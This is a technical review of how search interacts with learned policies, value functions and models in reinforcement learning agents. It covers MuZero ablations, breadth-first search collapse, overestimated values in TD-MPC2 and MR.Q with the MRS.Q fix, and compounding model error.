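MuZero ran 10 simulations per decision in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks. Hamrick and colleagues trained ten copies for each task from different random starting points and reported medians. The full program solved 97% of Sokoban levels and won 72% of its Go games.

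### Switching search on and off

MuZero uses search to compute its learning targets, to choose actions while it collects training data, and to choose actions when it is tested after training. Hamrick and colleagues built versions that search for only some of these purposes. A version that doesn't search to choose actions samples them from the learned policy, and one that doesn't search for learning targets looks only one step ahead to compute them.

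| Version | Learning targets | Actions in training | Actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one step ahead | policy | policy | 46.7% |
| Learn | full search | policy | policy | 68.5% |
| Data | one step ahead | search | policy | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | full search | search | policy | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | search | search | 100% |

On this scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program. Search during training accounts for most of the difference in score between One-Step and the full program. Better targets and better training data each add about 20 points, and together they add about 44.

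One-Step also differs from the others in that its model learns to predict one step ahead, while theirs learn to predict five. Some of the gain could therefore come from training a better model and not from searching with it. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka et al., 2021) reports such an effect in a program that learns a model like MuZero's but acts directly from its policy and never looks more than one step ahead when it computes its learning targets. The program still scored lower on Atari when its model learned to predict only one step.

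The medians hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, the middle columns use the same percentage scale, and the last two give the actual scores of Learn+Data and full MuZero. The only difference between these two variants is that full MuZero also searches at test time.

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Score without search at test time | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
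| Acrobot | 0 | 28 | 33 | 203 | 620 |
| Cheetah | 89 | 76 | 95 | 840 | 886 |
| Humanoid | 77 | 86 | 88 | 692 | 788 |
| Hero | 92 | 109 | 100 | 29,970 | 29,917 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46 | 58 | 93 | 41,960 | 45,347 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 | 300 | 310 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 9x9 Go | 49 | 35 | 56 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Search at test time triples the score on Acrobot and raises the win rate in Go from 0.40 to 0.72. It makes little or no difference in Hero, Minipacman, Cheetah and Ms. Pacman. In Sokoban, it cuts the share of unsolved levels from 15% to 3%, although the gain in score looks small. The median score of 90.3% for Learn+Data makes the benefit of search at test time look small, but the mean of the same eight scores is 81% because of the low scores in Acrobot and Go.

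The version that did not use search to choose its training actions earned no reward on Acrobot, although it did once the researchers added the penalty for poor reconstruction. The version without search in its learning targets solved no Sokoban levels when its policy was tested alone. The search may still have solved some levels during training without the policy learning from them.

Every version with a full search also had the learned policy prior and value function, so the table measures only how much *guided* search helps.

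### How deep the search has to look

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the depth of the search tree during training, then scored the resulting policy without search. They limited the depth to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, and kept the number of simulations the same. Depth made little difference in most tasks. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96 in Go and between 0.5 and 0.6 in Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman. In Minipacman it was −0.88, so deeper trees tended to score lower there. Even in Go and Sokoban, a depth of two gave reasonable results.

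In another experiment, the program used the pUCT selection rule only near the root. Further down, it sampled actions from the policy prior alone, ignoring the returns and visit counts from earlier simulations. This had no detectable effect outside Go.

The number of simulations mattered more. Using more simulations during training generally produced a stronger policy in every task, though in many tasks performance fell when there were too many. Two simulations per decision were enough to learn well in Ms. Pacman, but in Go the program didn't learn at all with small numbers of simulations.

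Hessel and colleagues later confirmed on a larger scale that Atari rarely requires deep search. Across 57 games, their Muesli agent reached a median of 1,041% of the human score, against 1,047% for MuZero with a similar network. Without any search, Muesli also won about 75% of its 9x9 Go games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. A comparable program with MCTS still did better, and adding MCTS to Muesli at test time narrowed the gap.

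Most of the eight tasks are therefore poor tests of the effects of bad guidance, because a policy can learn to play them well without much search. Hamrick and colleagues similarly concluded that popular benchmarks may not test sophisticated reasoning, even those that seem to require it, such as Sokoban.

### An exact model and a larger budget

To test their claim, Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained programs for every task except Go and changed only the search at test time. They raised the search budget to as many as 625 simulations per decision, first with the learned model and then with the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between the budget and the score, which is 1 if every increase in the budget raises the score and −1 if every increase lowers it.

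| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |

With the learned model, only Acrobot and Sokoban clearly gained from a larger search budget. Across tasks, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 points below the score at the usual budget, possibly because errors in the model accumulate on longer paths. With the simulator, more search helped in every task except Hero, but the gains were small. At 25, 125 and 625 simulations, MuZero with the simulator scored a median of only about 2 points more than ordinary MuZero.

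Ms. Pacman is the exception, since its score more than doubled at 625 simulations. However, the simulator gave the search information that a player doesn't have. After Pacman eats a power pill, the ghosts are edible for a limited time. The simulator's internal state includes when that time will end, but four screens are not enough to tell. Hamrick and colleagues point this out and say that the gain may be more than a realistic model could achieve.

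The 2-point median is weaker evidence about guidance than it seems. Ordinary MuZero already solved 96% of Sokoban levels in this test, so a perfect model could add at most 4 points there. On Cheetah, MuZero scored 897 out of a possible 1,000. Its policy and value function were also strong in these tasks because it had trained on exactly the same ones. The result therefore shows that MuZero loses little by using its learned model on tasks it has trained on, but it doesn't show how much an exact model would help a program with poor guidance.

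*IMWM* (2026) comes closer to that question. Its planner samples action sequences, keeps those that a learned model predicts will end closest to the goal, and samples again near them. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the real environment, changing nothing else, the planner barely improved, and its performance fell on one task. Even with the real environment, it did worse than a version that used a learned "intuition model" alongside the world model. *IMWM* attributes the remaining failures to the search. The comparison leaves out one task because the planner already did well there with its learned model, so it covers only tasks where the planner had room to improve.

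### Breadth-first search

In the most direct test of the claim, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and tries every action at one depth before going deeper. When this search uses the simulator as its model, the value function is the only learned part it uses.

Scores dropped sharply with any amount of search, whether it used the learned model or the simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action and pick the one that leads to the highest value, but this scored far worse than sampling from the policy without search. At 625 simulations, the search covers three full levels of the Sokoban tree and three quarters of the fourth.

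Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function and the policy do not match. A trained program seldom takes actions to which its policy gives a low probability, so the value function has learned little about the states they lead to and makes larger errors there. MCTS with a good prior mostly avoids those states, but breadth-first search visits all of them and is therefore prone to overestimating their value. The researchers also say that in environments with rare rewards, any planner that relies on the value function without the prior will have this problem.

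Besides lacking the prior, the breadth-first search differed from MCTS in two ways. It passed the highest value up the tree instead of the mean, and it chose the action with the highest value instead of choosing by visit counts. Suppose a bad action has 25 leaves below it, all worth 0, and the value function wrongly gives one of them a value of 1. The mean for that action is 0.04, but the maximum is 1. A search that ignored the prior but kept averaging could have tolerated errors that ruined this one.

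Another, simpler explanation for two of the robots is that they have too many actions for the search to try. Cheetah has six joints with five settings each, or 15,625 combinations. If the search treats each combination as a separate action, 625 simulations can try at most 4% of them at the first level. Humanoid has $5^{21}$ combinations, about $5 \times 10^{14}$, so a search that ignores the prior would almost certainly never try a good action, however accurate its values.

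The experiment shows that MuZero's value function can't support an exhaustive search that backs up maximum values. It doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from losing the prior. Hamrick and colleagues also didn't test the opposite case, a search with the prior but no value function. Their claim that search needs a good policy or value function, rather than both, therefore depends on other evidence, such as Levin tree search, which solved every Sokoban level in its test with a policy alone.

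*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compares MuZero's learned prior with a uniform one in MCTS, on the balancing task Cart Pole, the landing game Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The learned prior made the search more efficient. This advantage shrank quickly as the number of simulations grew when the search used the true model, but not when it used MuZero's own model, apparently because the prior also keeps the search away from places where the model is wrong. These games have only a few actions per step, so a uniform prior hurts less in them than it would in Go. Still, the results suggest that losing the prior is not enough to cause a collapse when the model is exact and the search averages its leaf values.

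*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) provides independent evidence for the mismatch between policy and value. It introduced a measure that compares the policy's move probabilities with those the value function would imply, and found that the two disagreed when AlphaZero played tic-tac-toe, a 4x4 version of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A computer can work out the true value of every position in these games. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis on the same work, gives an example in which the policy picks a winning move while the value function predicts a loss. AlphaZero still played these games optimally with search, but considerably worse when it sampled moves from its policy. MCTS can evidently tolerate some disagreement between the policy and the value function.

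### The same collapse in another program

Hamrick and colleagues tested only one family of programs, and MuZero's values might have been unusually fragile. The closest replication is *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021), which added an exhaustive search of up to four steps to Rainbow, an algorithm that learns action values and normally acts without search. The search used an exact Atari emulator as its model and chose the action leading to the highest sum of rewards and leaf value.

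In many games the score dropped, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was largest with one step of lookahead. In one Breakout position the ball is falling and "left" is the right move. Rainbow's action values correctly rank "left" highest, but a one-step search picks "right" because Rainbow overrates the states that follow the other moves, which it hardly ever visited. Rainbow and its one-step search agreed on the action in 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite, which has 18 actions and had the worst losses.

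Hallak and colleagues then made a small change to the search, subtracting a penalty from every branch that starts with an action Rainbow wouldn't have chosen. The penalty is larger when the value estimates for those actions change a lot between the root and the next state. With the penalty, scores rose steadily as the search went deeper. At a depth of four, the score had more than doubled in several games, and in BeamRider it was about five times as high as without search. Asteroids was the one game where search without the penalty did just as well.

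This result contradicts the impression that search at test time is worth little on Atari. Rainbow is much weaker than MuZero, so the search had more mistakes to correct. But the result is consistent with the claim that search needs guidance, because a penalty for departing from the program's usual choice steers the search toward reliable branches, much as a policy prior does.

Hallak and colleagues also trained programs from scratch with the search choosing the actions. Here plain search helped, with no prior and no penalty. After two days of training, the score in Ms. Pacman was 1,644 with one step of lookahead and 4,021 with four, against 2,398 for an ordinary learner without search. Exhaustive search with maxima can therefore work when the value function has learned from the states that the search reaches. In the earlier tests, it failed when combined with values from a program that had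 never used search to choose its actions.

### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also tested programs in situations the programs had not trained for. They trained Minipacman programs on 5, 10 or 100 fixed mazes from their random generator, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on the game's standard, hand-made maze. At test time the search used either the learned model or the simulator.

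With the learned model, search improved the score very slightly up to 125 simulations, and beyond that the score dropped sharply. With the simulator, which is an exact model, the gains were larger, especially for programs trained on few mazes, and the score did not begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. But even with thousands of simulations, the score levelled off far below that of a program trained on the test mazes.

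Hamrick and colleagues attribute the decline at 3,125 simulations to errors in the policy and value function, since the model had no errors. They regard it as a milder form of the collapse seen with breadth-first search. The prior keeps MCTS near familiar states for longer, but a large enough budget takes the search to states where the values are wrong.

"Ineffective" is too strong a word for these results, because the search did help, and with the simulator it helped most in the programs with the worst guidance. The policy and the value function had both learned from the same few mazes, so the test weakened them together and doesn't show which one the search needed more.

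Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, ran a cleaner version of this test. They trained AlphaZero on an 8-by-8 grid crossed by two walls, each with one hole, and then moved the holes. The search had an exact model of the new grid, but its policy and value function still guided it toward the old holes. When the two holes swapped sides, standard AlphaZero did badly even with a relatively large search budget. Replacing the learned prior with a uniform one helped when only one hole had moved, but performance was still far from good.

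The results so far support Hamrick and colleagues, but Tamassia and Böhmer then got nearly optimal play from the same networks with small search budgets by changing only the search. They removed the exploration bonus, kept the search tree from one move to the next, and deleted any action that leads back to a state already on the current path.

The last change, blocking loops, mattered most. Without it, the score stayed close to zero at every budget. Suppose the old hole is now a wall. A step into the wall leaves the program in the same square, which the value function still scores highly. Only the discount factor of 0.95 per step lowers the estimate, so the search has to walk into the wall 14 times in a row before the value halves. With loops blocked, it has to try a different move after one attempt.

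A better search algorithm can thus partly make up for bad guidance. But the grid has at most 64 states, so a search that never expands a state twice would find the goal without any guidance, just as it opens the ten-button lock. Tamassia and Böhmer leave larger environments to future work. Loop blocking would help much less in a game like Go, where positions rarely repeat.

### What the model is for

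The maze results led Hamrick and colleagues to ask whether a program needs a model at all if its policy and value function already work in new situations. They suggest that building knowledge of how the world works into the policy's structure, or learning good abstractions, may matter at least as much as learning better models.

Part of the answer is that a policy or value function can be good enough to guide a search without being good enough to act on directly. On Acrobot and in Go, the same networks did much better with search than without it. In the thirty-step puzzle, a policy too weak to use alone could still guide Levin tree search. But those tasks were familiar, and the question is about new ones.

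A program may also benefit from learning a model even if it hardly uses the model to search. Anand, Walker, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained each program on 500 levels per game and tested it on levels not used in training.

| Program | Score on new levels |
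|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also learns to predict its own future hidden states | 0.64 |

The scale runs from the lowest possible score to the highest. Learning a model without searching accounts for 0.09 of the 0.14 points between Q-learning and MuZero, and using the model to search and to train the policy accounts for the other 0.05. Improving the model's predictions, as shown in the last row, adds another 0.14 points.

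Entirely new tasks were much harder. In Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at its ten training tasks but only 26.5% at tasks it hadn't seen, where Q-learning succeeded in 6.8%. With 45 training tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new tasks and Q-learning in 10.8%. Search and a model helped, but Anand and colleagues describe the transfer as weak. One reason they suggest is that a model trained only to predict rewards and values may overrepresent what mattered in the old tasks.

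A model can also generalise where a value function can't. The rule for pushing a Sokoban box is the same in every level, while the value of a position depends on the whole layout. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that learning a model helped more than replaying stored experience in environments like this, whose separate parts behave simply but can combine in very many ways. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and policies, so it may be a poor test of this idea.

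Hamrick and colleagues also suggested that it may be prudent to skip search at test time in many standard environments, since it adds so little. But *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) describes a method that learns its policy and action values from real experience, uses its model only to search over actions when it has to act, and did better than strong methods without a model. The learned action values guide its search, so this result is consistent with the claim that search needs good guidance. It also shows that a program with good values can still gain from searching, though search slows each decision and the model takes a lot of compute to train.

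## Search and overestimated values in continuous control

Adding search can make a program perform much worse even if it already has a good policy and value function. Chang and colleagues tested the same three-step search on two robot-control programs with about equally accurate models. The search helped one program on most tasks and made the other much worse. Chang and colleagues attribute the second result to overestimated values.

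### The highest of many estimates

Suppose a robot can choose among several actions, each truly worth 50, and its value function estimates each one with an independent random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of them tends to be above 50.

| Actions compared | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 |
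| 10 | 57.7 |
| 100 | 62.5 |
| 500 | 65.2 |

The mistake is harmless here because every action is equally good. It becomes harmful when the value function is more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose one familiar action is worth 50 and its estimate is exact, while nine unfamiliar actions are worth 40 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. In 79% of cases, at least one of the nine has a higher estimate than the familiar action, and the program loses 10 by choosing it. With a hundred unfamiliar actions, this is practically certain. A larger search then makes the decision worse, even if the model has no errors.

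The errors also spread during training. Programs of this kind usually learn action values from a target that looks one step ahead:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy network would take there. Training pushes the policy network towards the action with the highest estimated value, so the last term is close to a maximum over noisy estimates. If this overestimation adds only 0.1 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ the values settle 9.9 too high, because each state's estimate includes the discounted error of the next.

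Without search, experience corrects much of this. The policy network takes the overrated action, the return is disappointing, and the estimate falls.

### How TD-MPC2 searches

TD-MPC2 learns an encoder, a model that predicts the next hidden state and the reward, a policy network and five value functions. Like MuZero's, its model doesn't have to reconstruct what the robot observes. TD-MPC2 chooses an action in five steps, using a method called model predictive path integral control.

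1. The policy network plays out 24 sequences of three actions in the learned model.
2. The program draws another 488 sequences from a normal distribution centred on its plan from the previous time step.
3. It gives every sequence the usual MPC score, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 Q(s_3, \pi(s_3))$.
4. It keeps the 64 best sequences and computes their average and spread, giving more weight to higher scores. These define the distribution for the next round of random sequences.
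5. After six rounds, it picks one of the best 64 at random, favouring those with higher scores, and executes the first action.

Each decision therefore compares about 3,000 sequences and calls the model about 9,000 times.

### Two policies in one program

During training, TD-MPC2 chooses its actions by search, so the data show the results of those actions. But the learning target evaluates $\pi(s')$, the action the policy network chooses, which can be very different from the one the search would choose.

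Suppose in some state the policy network favours action A, which has an estimate of 60 but is worth only 40. The search tries A in the model and finds poor rewards over the next three steps, so the program takes B instead, which is worth 50. The program records the outcome of B and corrects its estimate for B. The estimate for A stays at 60, and every state that leads here gets a target based on 60.

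The error also affects the search, because the search uses the policy network's action to value its leaves. When this state is a leaf, the search values it at 60 and, from three steps away, chooses actions that lead to it. Reaching the state doesn't correct the error, because the target for the previous step still uses A.

In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured value overestimation in TD-MPC2 by comparing its value estimate at the start of an episode with the average return of 100 episodes played by the policy network alone.

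| Task | Numbers in each action | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stand | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trot | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, run | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159% means the estimate is more than twenty times the true return. Such percentages probably look extreme partly because a poor policy network earns very little, so the error is divided by a small true return. Lin and colleagues also chose to measure the error at the start of the episode because errors from all later states have accumulated there.

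Lin and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the performance gap between the search and the policy network. In each round of training, the bound multiplies the previous gap by $(1+\gamma^h)/(1-\gamma^h)$, where $h$ is the search horizon. That is about 66 for a three-step search with $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound allows the gap to explode but doesn't show that it does, and they call it quite loose. In their experiment on the humanoid running task, overestimation with a one-step search grew almost linearly over two million steps. With a three-step search, it grew faster at first and then slowed down.

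*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for the gap by comparing TD-MPC2's policy network with and without search. On a simple walking robot, the network alone performed about as well as it did with search. On the humanoid and dog running tasks, the network alone improved little, while the network with search kept scoring highly.

### The same search in MR.Q

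MR.Q, the 2025 algorithm whose scores fell in 16 of 17 tasks when Chang and colleagues added search, is built much like TD-MPC2. It learns to predict the next hidden state and the reward, but it uses these predictions only to learn good representations of states and actions, and it acts directly from its policy network. It has two value functions and uses the smaller estimate in its learning target.

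Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q the search procedure from TD-MPC2 and used it to choose actions during data collection. They compared the programs' models using two measures. The *dynamics error* measures how far the predicted hidden states are from the real ones over three steps. The *unroll error* measures how far the search's score for a plan is from the true return, computed in the simulator. The table gives five of the 17 tasks, with MR.Q's figure before TD-MPC2's.

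| Task | Dynamics error ($\times 10^{-5}$) | Unroll error | Change in score from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 3.2 / 4.9 | 2.3 / 3.4 | −174 / +40 |
| Dog, trot | 2.6 / 8.2 | 3.3 / 69.3 | −207 / +80 |
| Humanoid, stand | 5.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 41.2 | −757 / +234 |
| Walker2d (Gym) | 2.5 / 3.3 | 36.6 / 43.6 | −5,870 / −1,963 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 / 11.5 | 136.9 / 538.9 | +166 / −1,901 |

MR.Q had the lower dynamics error in 13 of the 17 tasks and the lower unroll error in 11, so a worse model can't explain why search hurt it.

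The top three tasks in the table belong to the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000. Search raised TD-MPC2's score in 11 of the 12 tasks tested from that suite, but in only one task from Gym, an older set of five simulated robots. TD-MPC2 therefore has the same weakness in a milder form.

Averaged over each full benchmark, search cut MR.Q's score from 1.46 to 0.67 on Gym, where 1 is the score of the older algorithm TD3, and from 0.84 to 0.65 of the maximum on the 28 DeepMind Control tasks. But on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, search made little difference in the version without hands (0.48 to 0.46) and helped in the version with hands (0.31 to 0.38).

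The accuracy figures come from only 50 states and actions along the path of each fully trained program. A value function can be accurate there and badly wrong about the thousands of other actions that the search considers, which fits Chang and colleagues' explanation.

Chang and colleagues then compared the value estimates with the returns that the programs earned when acting, including search for the programs that used it. This is a stricter test of whether the values suit the search than the one by Lin and colleagues, who used the returns of the policy network alone. MR.Q's values became too high in nearly every task once it used search, and the overestimation was lowest in Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2's overestimation was lower overall, but it was high in one dog task and four Gym tasks, the five tasks where search lowered its score.

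### The lowest of ten estimates

This pattern is only a correlation, so Chang and colleagues reduced the overestimation directly. They trained ten value functions and always used the lowest estimate. The value functions start from different random weights, so they tend to agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones.

In the example with nine unfamiliar actions, if the value functions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one inferior action looks better than the familiar one falls quickly.

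| Value functions, using the lowest estimate | Chance that an inferior action looks best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 in 11 million |

Real value functions learn from the same data and share some of their errors. If all ten share half of their error variance, the chance is about 4%, so the method cannot remove a mistake that every value function makes.

Taking the lowest estimate can also make the search miss good actions. If one of the unfamiliar actions were truly worth 60, the lowest of ten independent estimates would average about 45, so the search would usually pass over it.

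The resulting program, MRS.Q, uses the lowest estimate both in the learning target and at the leaves of the search. Its other changes to MR.Q are small. MRS.Q drops the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions, because search already varies them enough. It also normalises the hidden states as TD-MPC2 does and gives more weight to predicting the next state and the end of the episode.

The table gives average scores after one million steps of training, with ten runs per task. SimbaV2 is a strong method that does not use search. TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM are versions of TD-MPC2 that train the policy network to imitate the search.

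| Program | Search | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
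| BOOM | yes | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q has the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, but its lead is clear only on HumanoidBench with hands. On Gym and on HumanoidBench without hands, its confidence intervals overlap the runner-up's. On DeepMind Control it comes fifth, behind BMPC, BOOM and both programs without search. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less harm there because the tasks give smooth, frequent rewards and never end early.

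The repaired search scores 0.08 higher than MR.Q on Gym and 0.27 higher on the hardest benchmark, but 0.03 lower on DeepMind Control. It takes 53 hours to train on one Gym task, compared with 10 for MR.Q. The paper doesn't report scores for MR.Q with ten value functions and no search, so some of the gain may not come from the search.

Experiments that change one part of MRS.Q at a time are better evidence for the explanation.

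| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 value functions | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 value functions | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 value functions | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Lowest of two picked at random, not of all ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Average instead of lowest estimate in the search | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

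With two value functions, MRS.Q scores about 0.18 on the tasks with hands, which is lower than MR.Q scores without search. The last row shows that cautious value estimates matter at the leaves as well as in the learning target. The drop it lists for Gym is probably too small, since the paper's scores for the individual tasks imply a drop of 0.72.

When Chang and colleagues had TD-MPC2 use the lowest of ten value estimates, its average score rose by 0.11 on the tasks with hands and by 0.02 to 0.07 on the other benchmarks. The gain on Gym was within the noise.

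Using more value functions can make the search too cautious on some tasks. With 2, 5, 10 and 20 value functions, MRS.Q scored 604, 516, 468 and 304 on Acrobot, and 379, 362, 267 and 149 on a task where a one-legged robot has to hop. A search that always takes the lowest estimate may undervalue the unfamiliar movements these tasks require. On humanoid walking, the scores were higher with more than two value functions, at 527, 818, 833 and 811.

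### Pulling the policy towards the search

Another way to close the gap is to make the policy network behave more like the search. The training data would then cover the actions that the learning target asks about. Lin and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines of TD-MPC2's code to do this. For an action $a$ drawn from the policy network, their version maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)$$

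where $\mu$ is the distribution of actions that the search produced when the program collected the data. The last term penalises actions that the search would rarely have chosen. The middle term, which TD-MPC2 already had, keeps the policy network from settling on one action too soon.

After two million steps, this more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench with hands. The average gain on seven hard DeepMind Control tasks was slight. Overestimation fell in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues had measured it. In two test tasks, a policy network that only imitated the search and ignored the value function did almost as well. Keeping the policy close to the data therefore seems to matter more than how the policy improves on that data.

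BMPC, from Wang and colleagues, trains its policy network only to imitate the search. Stored search results go out of date as the program improves, so at every tenth update BMPC repeats the search for 20 stored samples and saves the new results. The number of samples it refreshes is about 0.8% of the number it trains on, compared with at least 99% for earlier methods of this type. On the same seven tasks, BMPC reached 90% of the final score after 90,000 steps on average, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2, and its policy network alone played nearly as well as the search.

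Wang and colleagues also tested why imitation helps. They trained a better policy network by imitation and used it only to suggest sequences to the search, while the value function kept learning from TD-MPC2's old policy. Results improved only when the value function learned from the better policy instead. In this kind of search, a good policy helps mainly because it produces a good value function.

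*Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes BOOM, which trains its policy network to maximise the value function and also to imitate the search, with more weight on actions with high estimated values. The table gives the paper's average scores on seven tasks from each benchmark.

| Program | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 746 | 339 |
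| BMPC | 836 | 512 |
| BOOM | 878 | 821 |

They also prove that if the policy network stays close to the search, the two can't differ much in return. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest divergence between them in any state, and no reward is larger than $R$, their returns differ by at most $R\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 14% of the largest possible return.

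A later method of this kind, from *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025), beat BOOM's published scores on all seven dog and humanoid tasks in DeepMind Control after one million steps. On humanoid running, for example, it scored at least 567, compared with 443 for BOOM.

### Which remedy works better

Each side has an argument against the other. Chang and colleagues found that the actions chosen by the search change much more over the course of training than those chosen by the policy network. A policy network that imitates the search therefore has to learn from targets that keep changing. Lin and colleagues object to methods that lower the values of unfamiliar actions, because these can keep the search from exploring enough. They offer this as an intuition about one such method, conservative Q-learning, and did not test it. MRS.Q's results on the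 humanoid tasks count against a general version of the objection, but its falling scores on Acrobot and hopping are consistent with it.

The scores are hard to compare because the papers train for different lengths of time. On humanoid running with hands, BOOM scored 682 in its own paper after up to four million training steps, but 45 in Chang and colleagues' test, which stopped at one million. MRS.Q scored 783 in that test. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) ran the imitation methods for three million steps in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, but did not include MRS.Q. On their running task, BOOM reached 596 and TD-M(PC)² reached 852. So MRS.Q learns faster on these tasks, but nobody has shown that it stays ahead with longer training.

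The two remedies can also work together. Boyalakuntla and colleagues started from TD-M(PC)² and lowered a leaf's value when the value functions disagreed about it. They also used several real rewards in the learning target and gave more weight to imitating successful episodes. The average score rose on eight of 13 HumanoidBench tasks and fell on the other five. On the hardest balancing task it rose from 98 to 387, but only to 206 without the penalty for disagreement. Each average comes from three runs that differed widely, and on the running task the combination scored 658, against 852 for TD-M(PC)² alone.

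### A good policy that search made worse

MR.Q had a strong policy and value function by the usual standards. It was among the best programs on Gym and DeepMind Control, and its value estimates were reasonably accurate along the path its own policy took. Adding search still cut its Gym score by more than half. Good guidance in Hamrick and colleagues' sense therefore does not guarantee that search will help. The values must also be accurate for the actions the search considers, which can be very different from any the policy would take.

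The same weakness made MuZero's scores collapse under breadth-first search. TD-MPC2's search does use the policy, but only lightly. The policy network supplies 24 of the 512 sequences in each round, and the rest start spread across the whole range of possible actions. Unlike MuZero's selection rule, the scoring gives no extra weight to the policy's suggestions, so the search favours an overrated sequence whether or not it came from the policy.

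The results also show that a good policy cannot always make up for a bad value function. Levin tree search can work with a policy alone, but the three-step search relies on the value function to evaluate everything after the third step. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the value function remains the main bottleneck in such methods.

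## Errors in a learned model and the role of the policy prior

Search hurt MR.Q because of its value function, not its model. But learned models also have errors, which grow with every step the program plans ahead. These errors limit how deep a search can usefully go, and they make the policy prior useful for more than saving simulations.

### How a small error grows

A program that plans with a learned model predicts the second state from its own prediction of the first, so it starts each step from a slightly wrong place. Suppose the model is off by at most $\varepsilon$ when it starts from a correct state. Suppose also that when two starting states differ by $x$, its predictions from them differ by at most $Lx$. If the predicted state is already off by $e$, the next one is off by at most $Le + \varepsilon$. After $n$ steps this adds up to

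$$e_n \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a bound of this kind. (The number $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant.)

| Steps planned | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε | ε | ε |
| 5 | 3.4ε | 5ε | 7.4ε |
| 10 | 4.5ε | 10ε | 26ε |
| 20 | 4.9ε | 20ε | 187ε |

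One remedy is to train the model under a constraint that keeps $L$ small, but this can't help much if the environment itself is unstable. For example, when a pole is balanced on its end, a slight tilt grows, and a model that didn't reproduce this growth would be wrong from the first step.

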